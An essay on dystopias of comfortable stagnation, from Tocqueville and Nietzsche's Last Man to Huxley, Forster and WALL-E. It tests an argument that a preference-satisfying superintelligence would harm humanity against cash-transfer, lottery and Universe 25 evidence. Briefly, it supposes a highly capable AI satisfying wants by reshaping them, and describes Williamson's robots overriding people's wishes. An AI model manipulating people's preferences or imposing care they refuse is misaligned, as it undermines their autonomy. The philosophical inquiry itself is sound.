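# Dystopias of comfortable stagnation, from Nietzsche's Last Man to WALL-E, and what they show about superintelligent AI

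## The stories, the terms and the argument they are used to support

Comfortable stagnation is a lasting condition in which people are safe and content but no longer develop their abilities, their knowledge or their aims. Writers, and later film-makers, have imagined it since the nineteenth century. In their works, a state or a machine usually supplies whatever people ask for, and hardly anyone minds that they no longer build or discover much.

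An early description comes from the French political thinker Alexis de Tocqueville, who had travelled in the United States and wondered what sort of despotism a democratic nation had to fear. In a chapter of *Democracy in America* that Liberty Fund's *Tocqueville on the form of despotism the government would assume* dates to 1840, he predicted a power that would "degrade men without tormenting them". It would keep its citizens secure, arrange their pleasures, direct their industry and divide up their inheritances. He compared it to a parent, but one that would keep its people children for good instead of preparing them for adulthood. The damage would come slowly, as the government took over more decisions and citizens, with fewer left to make, lost the ability to make them.

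George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four* (1949) is the standard example of a dystopia that rules by terror. Its state watches its subjects and tortures those who stray. Huxley's *Brave New World* (1932) describes a state that gets obedience by gentler means. It grows its citizens in bottles, uses hypnotic suggestion to make them love their work, and hands out soma, a drug that gives instant bliss with no side effects. Even the punishment for dissent is mild, since dissenters are exiled to Iceland to live among other people who like to argue. Margaret Atwood, in an introduction to the novel, calls this a softer form of totalitarianism. Orwell's novel is plainly a dystopia, but Atwood remarks that Huxley's is a utopia or a dystopia depending on one's point of view.

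Huxley expected the soft version to replace the hard one because he thought it was more efficient. In a letter to Orwell of October 1949, which Stichbury reproduces in *Aldous to George*, he predicted that rulers would find conditioning and drugs more effective than clubs and prisons, and would bring people to love "their servitude". Atwood, writing in 2007, thought it was still undecided which future would prevail. In her account, Huxley's had seemed to be winning after the Berlin Wall fell in 1989, but Orwell's seemed possible again after the attacks of September 2001.

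A critic hardly needs to argue that Orwell's world is bad, because its victims suffer. People in a comfortable dystopia do not complain, so a critic has to explain what is wrong with a life that the person living it likes.

### The main works

- 1840: Tocqueville describes an elected government that looks after its citizens so thoroughly that they forget how to run their own lives.
- 1883: Nietzsche, in *Thus Spoke Zarathustra*, introduces the "last human being", who wants warmth, health and small pleasures and nothing beyond them.
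- 1895: H. G. Wells, in *The Time Machine*, sends a traveller to a far future where the pretty, idle descendants of the upper classes play in the sun.
- 1909: E. M. Forster, in "The Machine Stops", puts humanity underground in the care of one machine that meets every need.
- 1932: Huxley imagines a world state that breeds and trains people to want the lives it gives them.
- 1947: Jack Williamson, in "With Folded Hands", lets loose robots that protect people from every risk, whether they like it or not.
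- 2008: the Pixar film *WALL-E* shows the passengers of a starship whom machines have waited on for generations.

Wells's *The Time Machine* fits the definition poorly. Its idle people are content but not safe, because the workers who live beneath them come up at night to eat them. The other works fit better, but they describe different processes. Nietzsche's people have come to want less. Huxley's state creates the wants it then satisfies, Forster's people lose the skills they would need to live without their machine, and Williamson's cannot get rid of their caretakers.

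### Preferences, and machines that satisfy them

A preference is a want that ranks one outcome above another. It is satisfied when the higher-ranked outcome happens, even if the person feels no pleasure or never finds out. Present preferences are what people want now, which can differ from what they would want after reflection or after someone had changed their preferences. For example, a smoker may want a cigarette now but, on reflection, want to stop wanting one.

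An adaptive preference is a want that has shrunk or shifted to fit what is available. The philosopher and social theorist Jon Elster, who made the term standard, took the idea in *Sour Grapes* (1983) from the fable of the fox who cannot reach a bunch of grapes and declares them sour. Richard Holton points out in his preface to the 2016 edition that the fable does not quite fit, because the grapes are not sour and the fox is mistaken about them. A fox who simply stopped wanting grapes would be a purer and more troubling case, because he would be making no mistake and would have no unsatisfied desire.

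In the chapter *Sour grapes* (2016 edition), Elster asks why individual wants should be the measure of justice when people adjust their wants to what is possible for them. This adjustment is a problem for any theory on which the right thing to do is to satisfy people's wants. Utilitarians who go by the wants of the fox in the fable record no loss when he goes without grapes, since he thinks they are sour. But he thinks so only because he was sure he would never get any.

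Holton separates two difficulties. The first is that if wants adapt without limit, any action will satisfy them, so the instruction to satisfy wants no longer favours one action over another. The second is that even where the instruction does favour one action, that action can look wrong, because the fox would have been better off with the grapes.

Some adaptation seems sensible, however. Stoics and Buddhists deliberately fit their desires to the world, and Holton allows that this can be rational. The fox differs from them because a blind mechanism changed his desire without his having any say in it. *In defense of adaptive preferences* (2009) goes further, arguing that many of the wants philosophers have dismissed as sour grapes are fully rational, and that the way to tell good ones from bad is the person's own appraisal of them. This test works well for an injured runner who comes to love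 coaching and is glad of the change. It is less helpful for Huxley's citizens, because the training that gave them their wants also shaped the judgement they would use to appraise those wants.

Superintelligence means an AI that outperforms the best humans at virtually every intellectual task. A preference-satisfying AI aims to bring about what people want. That definition doesn't settle whose wants count, whether present or reflective wants count, or whether the machine may satisfy a want by altering it. The last question matters because, as the fox shows, a gap between what people want and what they have can be closed by changing either one, and it might be easier for a very capable machine to change the wants.

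These questions have become practical. *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, a forecast published by the AI Futures Project in November 2026, gives a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 (Lifland, Halstead et al., 2026).

### The four-step argument

People who cite these stories as a warning about such a machine are usually relying on an argument like this one:

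1. Supply: the machine gives people what they now want.
2. Stagnation: people so supplied stop developing.
3. Loss: this is bad even if nobody minds.
4. Lock-in: the people concerned cannot leave this condition, or will not.

The conclusion is that a superintelligence that satisfies people's preferences would do humanity lasting harm, and that the people living with the harm would not report it.

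Supply is a claim about the machine, and it depends largely on the word "now". A machine that served people's reflective preferences might give them something quite different from what they were asking for, including difficulty, if they would choose that after thinking it over.

Human beings could stagnate in more than one way. They might lose interest in anything beyond their comforts, or they might stay interested but lose the means to pursue their interests, through what writers on AI call enfeeblement. This is the loss of human skill, knowledge and initiative through reliance on machines. Evidence for one kind of stagnation is not evidence for the other, since a person can forget how to navigate without a satellite and still have many places they plan to go.

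Loss is a judgement of value. Someone who thinks a life goes well exactly to the extent that the person's preferences are satisfied will reject this step, even if they accept the two steps before it. Anyone who accepts Loss has to explain what the contented life lacks without claiming that the people living it feel the lack.

Lock-in is a state of affairs that the people living in it can no longer change. Williamson's characters are in this position. People who could change their situation but don't care to are in a different one, and a critic of it has to explain why they should give up a life they like, which brings back the dispute over Loss.

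Tocqueville did not think the condition would last, at least where the people still elected their rulers. He argued that citizens who had given up governing themselves in small matters would choose their governors badly. The people would then tire of their representatives and of themselves, and would either create freer institutions or fall under a single master. So one of the earliest accounts of comfortable stagnation supports Stagnation well but Lock-in only weakly. However, Tocqueville was thinking of human governments, which are corrupt and inept often enough to make people weary of them, and a competent machine might not give people that reason to revolt.

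The conclusion requires all four steps to hold. Suppose, for illustration, that a reader gives each step an 80% chance of holding if the earlier ones do. The chance that all four hold is then 0.8⁴, or about 41%. Readers of a novel can easily overlook this, because the novelist depicts a world where all four have already happened.

### Stories as intuition pumps

The philosopher Daniel Dennett called stories used in this way "intuition pumps", meaning thought experiments built to draw out a particular judgement. In *Chapter 10 "INTUITION PUMPS"*, he told Brockman (1996) that they are stories, not arguments. They have no conclusion, and they work by getting the listener to say "Aha!" His examples included Plato's cave and Hobbes's state of nature. He thought the great examples were technically full of holes, but also that they were the real legacy of philosophy.

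Dennett first used the term "intuition pump" as a criticism, in 1980, against John Searle's Chinese Room. In that story, a man who knows no Chinese answers Chinese questions by following written rules, and the reader is supposed to conclude that no computer program could understand a language. *The Art and Science of Intuition Pumping* traces how Dennett's attitude then changed. By 2013 he was calling some intuition pumps excellent, some dubious and only a few deceptive. To tell them apart, he recommended a procedure he got from Douglas Hofstadter, "turn all the knobs", which means changing the details of the story that ought not to matter and checking whether the judgement stays the same. Hofstadter and Dennett listed at least five such knobs for the Chinese Room, including the size of the system and the speed at which the being inside it works.

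In a talk filmed for Big Think, Dennett applies the procedure to a story from a paper by Greene and Cohen about neuroscience and free will. Evil scientists design a man, "Mr. Puppet", to lead a life of crime. He kills someone when a drug deal goes wrong, and the reader is meant to conclude that he is not responsible. Dennett removes the scientists, whose intentions were supposed to be irrelevant, and then removes the design. He turns the victim into a witness to the man's embezzlement, makes the man a Harvard graduate at Lehman Brothers, and renames him "Captain Autonomy". By then, most of the urge to excuse him has gone. Dennett claims to have shown only that details that should not affect the reader's judgment affect it greatly, not that the man is responsible.

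Changing a story's details can show what drives a verdict, but it cannot by itself establish which version to believe. Dennett's retelling is an intuition pump too, because a Harvard embezzler invites blame about as strongly as the name "Puppet" invites pity. It is still fair to try the procedure on the dystopias, for instance by asking whether the passengers in *WALL-E* would seem so badly off if they were slim.

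A story can make a step of the argument easy to imagine, but that doesn't make the step true. Forster's people lose their skills because he wrote the story that way. In *Science as Intuition Pump*, Williams and Barwich (2025) interpret Dennett as holding that intuitions must be tested against scientific findings and revised when the findings contradict them. Supply, Stagnation and Lock-in should meet that standard because they are claims about what machines, people or institutions will do, and the evidence for them has to come from engineering, psychology and history.

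Loss is harder to treat in this way, because no experiment will show that a contented life without growth is a bad one. Here the reader's reaction to an imagined case is some evidence. Times Higher Education's review *Intuition Pumps and Other Tools for Thinking, by Daniel C. Dennett* objects that the word "intuition" makes such reactions sound like hunches, when they often express people's fundamental commitments. Dislike of Huxley's world may well express such a commitment, but it may also be dislike of the bottles and the drug. *The Art and Science of Intuition Pumping* quotes Dennett's rule of thumb that a thought experiment becomes less useful the further it departs from reality. By that rule, Tocqueville's government, with its petty regulations and its interest in people's inheritances, is a more useful case than WALL-E's starship.

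## Nietzsche's Last Man: how people come to want less

*Thus Spoke Zarathustra* is a work of philosophy told as a story about a sage who comes down to teach after ten years alone in the mountains. Nietzsche's sister, Elisabeth Förster-Nietzsche, recalls in her introduction to *Thus Spake Zarathustra* (Project Gutenberg edition, 1999) that he wrote the first part in about ten days in February 1883, during a cold winter when his health was bad. The Last Man appears in the book's Prologue. Some translators prefer "last human being" because the German word *Mensch* covers both sexes, but "Last Man" remains the usual name.

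### The speech in the market place

Zarathustra finds a crowd waiting in a market place for a tightrope walker and begins to preach. He announces the overman (*Übermensch*), a being as far above humans as humans are above apes, and asks his listeners what they have done to overcome the human. He tells them that the greatest thing they could experience is an hour of great contempt, in which their own happiness, reason and virtue disgust them as "a pitiful contentment". Someone shouts that they have heard enough about the tightrope walker and would now like to see him. Everybody laughs, and the tightrope walker takes this as his cue and begins his act.

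Zarathustra tries again. He says mankind is a rope over an abyss, stretched between the animal and the overman, and its greatness lies in being "a bridge and not a purpose". He says he loves those who work, invent or seek knowledge so that the overman may one day live, even if it destroys them. He also loves "the great despisers, because they are the great venerators", but the crowd keeps laughing.

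Zarathustra decides to appeal to his listeners' pride instead. They are proud of their education, which sets them above goatherds, and they hate to hear the word "contempt" applied to them. So he will describe the most contemptible person, presumably expecting them to recoil.

The last human beings have left the regions where life was hard, because they need warmth. They walk carefully and regard illness and mistrust as sins. They take a little poison now and then for pleasant dreams, and a lot at the end for a pleasant death. They quarrel but make up quickly to spare their stomachs. They have one little pleasure for the day and another for the night, and they look after their health. They blink when they ask what love, creation, longing, or a star is, and they blink again when they say, "We invented happiness."

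At this point the delighted crowd interrupts him. "Make us into these last human beings!" they shout, and they offer him the overman in exchange.

In Dennett's terms, the portrait is an intuition pump that fails on the first people who hear it. Nietzsche wants his readers to side with Zarathustra, so he has the last human beings hop about the earth and compares them to flea beetles. But he also wrote the crowd's answer, so he evidently knew that people could find these comforts appealing. The crowd doesn't object to the overman, but would rather not suffer for him themselves.

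### How the wants shrink

Nietzsche does not set out a causal sequence, but the details suggest one. People start by avoiding cold, strain and the risk of stumbling. Zarathustra says they are indifferent to wealth and poverty, and to ruling and obeying, because all of these are "too burdensome". None of these choices looks foolish on its own, and moving somewhere warmer is often a good idea. However, people who keep making them can no longer achieve anything that requires cold, strain or conflict. After a while they stop wanting such things and want only what a quiet life can provide.

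This is an adaptive preference that goes further than the fox's, because the fox still knows what grapes are. The last human beings have to ask what longing is. They seem to have lost the idea along with the desire, so they could not notice that anything was missing from their lives.

Self-contempt disappears too, and Zarathustra treats this as the decisive loss. The last human being is the most contemptible because he "can no longer have contempt for himself". People can despise themselves only if they fall short of a standard they respect. A pianist who winces at a recording of her own playing still knows how the piece ought to sound. This is why Zarathustra pairs despising with venerating. Someone with no standard above his present life has no reason to want to change, and so no reason to reverse the process that made him that way.

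Nietzsche's last human beings have no ruler. Zarathustra says, "No shepherd and one herd!", and nobody wants to rule because it is too much trouble. Tocqueville's citizens lose their powers to a government that takes over their decisions, whereas Nietzsche's people give theirs up without anyone taking them. They still work, because work is entertainment, but they make sure it never becomes a strain. Short retellings tend to leave this out and portray them as the idle subjects of some power that pampers them.

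The last human beings also need no police. Anyone who feels differently "goes voluntarily into the insane asylum", apparently having accepted the general view that wanting something else is an illness. The cleverest among them say that the whole world used to be insane.

The story therefore contains Stagnation and Loss but hardly any Supply, since no machine or state hands out the comforts. This makes it an awkward warning about an AI that satisfies people's preferences. If people can persuade themselves, without help, to want little, such an AI could end up serving small wants without doing anything sinister. But in that case the AI would not have caused the problem, and not building it would not fix it.

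On lock-in, Zarathustra calls the last human beings "ineradicable" and predicts a time when the soil will be too poor and tame for any tall tree to grow. But he is warning people who can still change course. He says that the soil is "still rich enough" and that his listeners still have the chaos in them that a person needs to "give birth to a dancing star". Nietzsche also gives little reason to think that exhausted soil could never recover. Conformity without a ruler might last a long time, because there is nobody to overthrow. But if a child wanted to do something difficult, such as climbing, the last human beings could stop the child only with the asylum, which people enter voluntarily.

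### Why Nietzsche thinks satisfaction is not enough

Nietzsche explains what is wrong with such a life more directly in later books. In *The Antichrist*, he defines happiness as the feeling "that power increases—that resistance is overcome", and adds that he means "not contentment, but more power". In aphorism 175 of *Beyond Good and Evil* (1886), he claims that people ultimately love their desire, not the thing they desire.

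The philosopher Bernard Reginster offers an interpretation that connects the two remarks. Nietzsche thought that a "will to power" drives all living things. Reginster reads this as a will to the activity of overcoming resistance, not to the state of having overcome it. Someone who wants that activity needs something that resists her. Once she succeeds, the activity is over, so she has to find a harder task. A chess player, for example, wants to win, but she would not want a friend to bribe her opponent to lose. If Reginster is right, a life in which every want was met immediately would contain no happiness of the kind Nietzsche cared about.

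Hedonism is the view that a life goes well to the extent that its pleasures outweigh its pains. By that measure, the last human beings are doing very well. But Nietzsche thought that trying to remove pain would make the pleasures small too. *Nietzsche's Critique of Utilitarianism* (Anomaly, 2005) discusses a passage of *The Gay Science* in which he calls happiness and unhappiness twins that either grow up together or "remain small together". He called the wish to abolish all suffering the "religion of comfortableness".

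Anomaly compares this with what philosophers now call the hedonic paradox, that people who pursue pleasure directly tend to get less of it. The paradox is a good objection to pursuing pleasure directly, but it doesn't show that hedonism is wrong as a measure of how well a life has gone. Anomaly observes that utilitarians, who want to maximise happiness overall, can take the advice. If some hardship makes people happier in the long run, a utilitarian will recommend it. John Stuart Mill already stressed the indirect benefits of intellectual struggle.

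Desire-satisfaction theories hold that a life goes well to the extent that the person gets what they want. They are harder for Nietzsche to dismiss because he too puts desire at the centre of life and thinks that different people flourish on different things. But he rejects the idea that it would be good to have no unsatisfied desires left. Whether a desire theorist has to accept that idea depends on how they count satisfied and frustrated desires. Suppose a last human being has 5 wants and satisfies all of them, while an ambitious painter has 100 and satisfies 60, and all the wants are equally strong. If the theorist goes by the proportion satisfied, the last human being's life goes better, by 100% to 60%. If the theorist subtracts the frustrated wants from the satisfied ones, the painter's life goes better, by 20 to 5.

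So people can score higher by wanting less only under the proportional version. But the other version has an odd result too, because someone with a hundred easy wants, such as a taste for a hundred kinds of biscuit, would score higher than the painter.

The desire theorist can also treat the wish for resistance as one more desire. The chess player wants an opponent who might beat her, so anyone who aims to satisfy her preferences should find her one. This answer works for her, but the last human beings have no such wish, so on this theory nobody fails them by leaving them in peace.

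Nietzsche faces the same difficulty. If every living thing has a will to power, the last human beings have it too and must be frustrated without knowing it, yet he depicts them as content. If they have lost it, his account of happiness explains why a striving person would hate to live as they do, but not why the life is bad for them. To condemn their life, he needs a standard that does not depend on what they want or feel.

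### Contentment, greatness and contempt

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nietzsche's Moral and Political Philosophy*, Nietzsche's standard was human excellence, the flourishing of what he called higher men. His favourite examples were Goethe, Beethoven, Napoleon and himself. On this interpretation, suffering has no value in itself, but nobody achieves anything great without it. Nietzsche may have been generalising from his own experience, since he claimed to reason with unusual clarity during three-day migraines. He expected free spirits to be cheerful, but he found it contemptible to make happiness one's aim.

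In the Prologue, Nietzsche criticizes one kind of contentment, not contentment in general. His own ideal of *amor fati*, or love of fate, is also a kind of contentment, because a person who has it wants nothing in life to be different, not even the pain. The last human beings don't want anything to be different either, but they are pleased with a life from which they have removed whatever they could not accept.

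The complaint is about small aims, and Nietzsche has two tests that can give opposite results. Suppose one man trains for ten years to break the record for toppling dominoes, while a composer writes masterpieces without effort. The first man overcomes far more resistance, so he should be happier by the definition of happiness in *The Antichrist*, but the composer's life is worth more by the standard of human excellence.

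An egalitarian, who holds that everyone's life matters equally whatever they achieve, will object to ranking lives in this way, and will welcome much of the portrait. Nobody is poor, nobody gives orders, and neighbours make up after a quarrel. Most people who have endured cold or hard work did not become great because of it. Zarathustra asks such people to serve as a bridge to someone else's greatness. Nietzsche had made a similar demand in an earlier essay, quoted by his sister, where he wrote that mankind should always be striving to produce great men and that "this and nothing else is its duty".

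The egalitarian can add that the contempt goes beyond tone. Just after defining happiness in *The Antichrist*, Nietzsche writes that "the weak and the botched shall perish", and that one should help them to do so. Readers who want to borrow the definition should at least be aware of this passage.

Even for someone who cares most about great achievements, it is not obvious why other people's comfort should harm the few who need to suffer for their work. A society could relieve suffering in general and make an exception for them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies on Nietzsche's behalf that he was worried about the effects of a culture, not the rules of a theory. In a culture that treats suffering as an evil and comfort as the goal, a potential artist will learn to see her own difficulties that way, and may spend her energy on getting rid of them instead of on her art. This is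 plausible, but it is a claim about how people behave, and a few famous sufferers who produced great work cannot establish it.

The reply also offers nothing to people without great gifts. I think a Nietzschean who wanted to persuade the egalitarian would do better to look at what happens next in the Prologue.

A jester startles the tightrope walker, who falls and lies dying beside Zarathustra. The walker calls himself not much more than an animal that has learned to dance for blows and treats. Zarathustra disagrees, saying that the man made danger his vocation, "and there is nothing contemptible about that".

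The tightrope walker is not a genius like Goethe, and he has just failed at his trade in front of the whole town. Zarathustra still honours him, for a quality almost anybody could have. Zarathustra had also told the whole crowd, not just a gifted few, that they still had chaos in them. On this reading, each of the last human beings has lost something, even if none of them would have been great. An egalitarian can accept that, since concern for people presumably includes concern for what they might become.

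The egalitarian version does not rank some lives above others, and scholars disagree about how much of Nietzsche's view remains without that ranking. The Stanford entry presents harm to higher men as his central objection to morality. Anomaly argues that Nietzsche attacks the utilitarians mainly for being inconsistent, because they try to make the herd happy by removing things it needs. Someone who only wants to know whether comfortable stagnation is bad can use the egalitarian version without settling what Nietzsche meant.

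### Rival claims on the Last Man

Transhumanists, who want to use technology to extend human abilities and life spans, were quoting the Prologue well before the current interest in AI. *Last Man or Overman?* (Zimmerman, 2011) cites a 1994 essay in which Max More, a leading transhumanist, used the overman speech to urge humanity never to stagnate. Zimmerman notes that the Last Man shares some of the movement's goals, such as less suffering and more widespread happiness. Most transhumanists also want greater intellectual, moral and artistic capacities, which brings them closer to Nietzsche. But their hope for very long lives does not, because Zarathustra teaches people to die at the right time and says that the last human being "lives longest".

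Zimmerman also asks whether anyone would still have to suffer to surpass the human if engineers could find the brain states behind courage, creativity and wise compassion and build them into people directly. He imagines Nietzsche first treating the idea with contempt, then accepting it with an enormous laugh. Whether Nietzsche should accept it depends on why he valued hardship. If suffering is only a means to excellence, a painless route would be just as good. But if happiness consists in overcoming resistance, as Reginster reads Nietzsche, the engineers could not supply happiness without also supplying resistance, and their improved people would need harder problems.

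The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), names the Last Man as an enemy, along with stagnation, bureaucracy and the precautionary principle. He quotes Nietzsche's portrait at length, including the herd, the madhouse and the blinking, but cuts most of the comforts: the move to warmer regions, the poison for pleasant dreams, the little daily pleasures and the care for health. Elsewhere he lists indoor heating and air conditioning among the triumphs of technology. A reader who knew the Last Man only from this excerpt would see a conformist and might not realise how comfortable he is.

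A critic in The Point turns the figure against Andreessen. The critic argues that Nietzsche's overman would overcome the fear and hatred of suffering, whereas Silicon Valley hopes to leave suffering itself behind, which makes its "technological supermen" perfect examples of last men. The essay's best evidence is a later episode of *Zarathustra*, in which a shepherd choking on a black snake bites off its head himself and jumps up laughing, transformed. The critic also quotes Andreessen's claim that markets divert people who might otherwise raise armies or start religions into "peacefully productive pursuits", and replies that working for a tech company is what a last man would do.

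The manifesto has other critics on both the right and the left. *Was Nietzsche a Techno-Optimist?*, in the conservative City Journal, argues that Nietzsche would almost certainly have rejected the manifesto's outlook as another secular form of Christianity, with technologists building the Kingdom of Heaven on Earth. On the left, Jacobin's *Marc Andreessen's "Techno-Optimist Manifesto" Is Just Old-School Reactionary Elitism* (2024) objects on egalitarian grounds.

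The critic in The Point is a little unfair to Andreessen, who wants more for people than comfort. He praises adventure and the satisfaction of building something new, and he thinks a universal basic income would turn people into "zoo animals". But he is mostly describing the people who make technology, and much of what they make saves everyone else effort. An engineer who spends five years building a delivery robot overcomes a great deal of resistance so that customers can get dinner without overcoming any. Both men could therefore be right, Andreessen about the engineer and his critic about the customer. If machines took over the engineering too, the engineer would become another customer, though Andreessen expects machines to extend what engineers can do instead.

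Andreessen also disagrees with Nietzsche about whether people can come to want less. He follows the economist Milton Friedman in holding that human wants are infinite, and he concludes that job growth can continue forever. Nietzsche thought that wants could shrink until a warm room and a little pleasure were enough. If Andreessen's view is true of everyone, nobody can become a Last Man, and it is hard to see why he needs to oppose the Last Man in his manifesto. Francis Fukuyama, who put the Last Man in the title of a 1992 book, worried that prosperous democracies might be producing him.

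## Do people stop striving once they are comfortable?

Fukuyama was not sure that the Last Man would stay content. Dostoevsky had raised a similar doubt in 1864, nearly twenty years before Nietzsche wrote the Prologue. Both gave reasons to question Stagnation's claim about motivation, that people who have what they want will stop trying for anything more.

### Two predictions of revolt

The narrator of Dostoevsky's *Notes from the Underground* is a bitter former civil servant in St Petersburg, usually known as the Underground Man. He is answering the Russian radicals of his day, who thought that people do harm only because they misunderstand their own interests, and that enlightened people would live in harmony in a planned society, which he calls a palace of crystal. He replies that people do not always want what is good for them. He says that a man who had every earthly blessing, and nothing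 to do but sleep, eat cakes and continue the species, would still play some nasty trick. He would risk even the cakes to prove that he is a man and not a piano key.

Dostoevsky's Underground Man is afraid of the crystal palace because it can never be destroyed and nobody could stick out their tongue at it, even secretly. He would happily creep into a hen-house to keep out of the rain, but he would not call it a palace out of gratitude. He objects to an order so perfect that it leaves no room for disagreement, rather than to comfort itself.

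This is weak evidence about what most people would do, since the speaker is fictional and odd even by the standards of the novel. He is also a poor example of striving. He has left his job, broods over old humiliations and admits to being lazy. A society of people like him would be discontented but would still not develop much. The stronger point in his favour is that a few wreckers might be enough to disrupt a comfortable society. If one person in a thousand felt as he does, a world of eight billion would contain eight million such people.

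Fukuyama's version depends more on pride than on spite. In his essay *The End of History?* (1989), he argued that liberal democracy had no serious rival left. The philosopher Alexandre Kojève had seen the final form of society in postwar Western Europe, which Fukuyama describes as "flabby, prosperous, self-satisfied" states whose grandest project was the Common Market. The essay ends by suggesting that centuries of boredom might restart history.

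Fukuyama (1992) argues in *The End of History and the Last Man* that people want others to acknowledge their worth, and that some want to be acknowledged as better than everyone else. If an earlier generation has already won the struggle for justice, such people will struggle against justice, because they cannot imagine living without a struggle. His examples include the crowds that cheered for war in 1914 and the French students of 1968, who rebelled in one of the freest and richest countries in the world.

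The students had political grievances too, so boredom may not have been the main cause. Fukuyama also allowed that business, sport and mountaineering could absorb the same ambition peacefully. This makes his prediction hard to test, because it fits whether comfortable people start wars or companies, and only widespread apathy would count against it. But he did identify a desire that is hard to satisfy for everyone, even with machines that could give everybody a house, because only one person can be the best climber in the world.

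### What people do with free money

A trial in Texas and Illinois tested the effects of a modest increase in comfort. From November 2020 to October 2023, two non-profit organisations gave 1,000 randomly chosen people $1,000 a month, with no conditions, and gave 2,000 others $50 a month for comparison. The participants were aged 21 to 40 and had an average household income of about $29,900 before the trial, so the larger payment raised it by about 40%. Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues (2024), in *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income*, analysed the results using surveys, state employment records and a phone app in which participants logged their days.

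The people who received $1,000 worked one to two hours a week less than the comparison group, a drop of around 5%. About four fewer in every hundred had a job. Their partners cut their hours by a similar amount. Leisure took up more of the freed time than anything else, and Vivalt and colleagues could rule out even small increases in time spent on childcare, exercise or self-improvement.

The payments made people more interested in starting a business and more willing to take financial risks. But recipients were not significantly more likely to start one, and the businesses they started were small, such as printing T-shirts or running a vending machine in an apartment block. The money had no significant effect on whether they earned degrees, though participants in their twenties may have got slightly more education.

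These results give little support to the hope that security will free people to study and invent, or to the expectation that it will make them idle. The main survey estimate is a reduction of 1.4 hours a week, or 12 minutes a day, which is too little time to become idle or to learn a difficult skill.

OpenResearch, the research organisation behind the study, interprets the results more hopefully. Its *Key Findings* on attitudes towards work reports that recipients came to value work slightly more, by 2% on a survey index. One recipient, Kenzie, was painting murals and customising tennis shoes when the trial began. She used some of the money to study for an insurance licence and had a formal job by the end. OpenResearch concludes that people worked less because they could choose jobs that suited their goals, not because they cared less about working. This may be true of Kenzie, but Vivalt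 and colleagues asked detailed questions about job quality and found no improvement on average.

Age may also matter. According to OpenResearch's *Key Findings* on employment, recipients under 30 were roughly four percentage points less likely to have a job, while the payments had no significant effect on those over 30. OpenResearch treats this comparison as exploratory.

A problem with the trial is that everyone knew when the money would stop. Abandoning a career for a three-year payment would be unwise, and recipients did more to look for jobs in the final year. Studies of lottery winners avoid this problem because winners keep the money.

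In *The Effect of Wealth on Individual and Household Labor Supply*, Cesarini, Lindqvist and colleagues followed about 200,000 Swedish lottery players. People who buy more tickets tend to win more and may differ in other ways too, so the economists compared only players whose winnings differed by chance. For example, winners of one lottery go on a morning television show and draw a second ticket that sets the size of their prize.

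A prize of one million kronor, about $140,000, reduced a winner's earnings by about 11,000 kronor a year, or 5.5% of the average. Earnings fell immediately and stayed lower for more than ten years, mostly because winners worked shorter hours. Winners were no more likely than others to change their employer or occupation. They also earned less from self-employment, although several earlier studies had found that windfalls encourage people to work for themselves. There is therefore no sign here that a lack of money had kept winners from starting businesses.

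These effects are small, but the prizes provided only a little comfort. If earnings kept falling at the same rate, a prize of about 18 million kronor, or $2.5 million, would reduce the average winner's earnings to zero. Most prizes in the study were far smaller than that, and the rate may well change for larger ones. Still, the calculation shows that people who work slightly less when they get a little money might stop working altogether if they never needed any.

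Paid work is also a rough measure of striving. A cashier who goes home early to practise the piano is developing more than one who stays late. And we learn little from averages about the few people who make most discoveries. If one recipient in the trial had used her free time to begin an important novel, average hours worked would have looked the same.

### Whether comfort wears off

Comfortable stagnation requires people to remain content, and psychologists long doubted that anyone could. They described a "hedonic treadmill", on which people get used to good fortune and return to their earlier level of happiness. The best-known support came from a 1978 study in which Philip Brickman and two colleagues compared lottery winners, people left paraplegic by accidents, and ordinary Americans. The winners were only slightly happier than the ordinary group, and the accident victims were less unhappy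 than one might expect.

Replication Index's *Life-Events, Adaptation, and SWB* (2026), a chapter on subjective well-being, explains why this study is weak evidence. The samples were small and the prizes were modest. Brickman's team questioned people only once, so they could not observe anyone adapting, and nobody replicated the study. An influential review then exaggerated its result by reporting that the accident victims were no less happy than other people.

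Later researchers followed the same people for years and found that adaptation varies. *Reactions to macro-level shocks and re-examination of adaptation theory using Big Data* quotes the psychologist Richard Lucas as writing that "adaptation is not inevitable". People who lose their jobs stay less satisfied until they find another. Those who move to a better home remain more satisfied with their housing, but their satisfaction with life as a whole hardly changes. *Association Between Lottery Prize Size and Self-reported Health Habits* cites earlier work in which Swedish lottery winners were still more satisfied with their finances more than a decade after winning.

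Replication Index attributes most of the harm from unemployment to lost income and some to lost status, so the unemployment results may not show that people need work to be happy. It contrasts unemployment with retirement, which has little effect on income or status. If that is right, people whose income and status were secure might not miss their jobs very much.

People can adapt in two ways, which affect ambition differently. The excitement of a new house may fade while its owner still thinks it is a good house and has no reason to move. Or her standards may rise, so that she wants a bigger one. Replication Index gives the example of two-bedroom apartments that now come with two bathrooms, when whole families used to share one. Rising standards would keep people busy, as Andreessen expects when he says that human wants are infinite. But a person whose main goal is a second bathroom is not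 developing in the sense that matters here, because she wants a more expensive version of the same thing.

The cash trial also casts doubt on the idea that people go back to work when their pleasure fades. Recipients reported greater well-being than the comparison group in the first year, but were no happier in the second and third. Over the same period, the gap in work and earnings generally widened, although it may have begun to close near the end. The pandemic makes the first year hard to interpret, but there is little sign that people worked harder to regain their earlier well-being.

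### Universe 25

People who think that abundance destroys motivation often cite an experiment by John B. Calhoun, a researcher at the US National Institute of Mental Health. He put eight mice in a walled enclosure called Universe 25, kept out predators, and supplied food, water and nesting material. The enclosure was a square about 2.6 metres across, according to *The Calhoun Experiment Study by Means of Agent-Based Modeling*, and its feeders could have supported about 9,500 mice.

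The colony never came close to that number. According to *Does Mouse Utopia Exist?*, the population doubled every 55 days at first, reached 620 by day 315, then grew more slowly to about 2,200. Females attacked or abandoned their young, and males stopped defending their territory. The last pup to survive was born on day 600, after which the colony declined towards extinction. Some males had withdrawn from fighting and courtship and did little except eat, sleep and groom themselves. Calhoun called these sleek, unscarred males "the beautiful ones", and they look very much like Nietzsche's last human beings.

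However, the mice had plenty of food but no way to leave. *Escaping the Laboratory* (Ramsden and Adams, 2009) describes Calhoun's early work as crowding experiments, and crowding alone could explain the withdrawal. A mouse that avoids other mice after repeated attacks is reacting to the attacks, not to free food. The Scientist reports that in some of Calhoun's other experiments, extra rooms let the animals avoid unwanted contact and largely prevented the social damage, which should not have happened if free food had been the cause.

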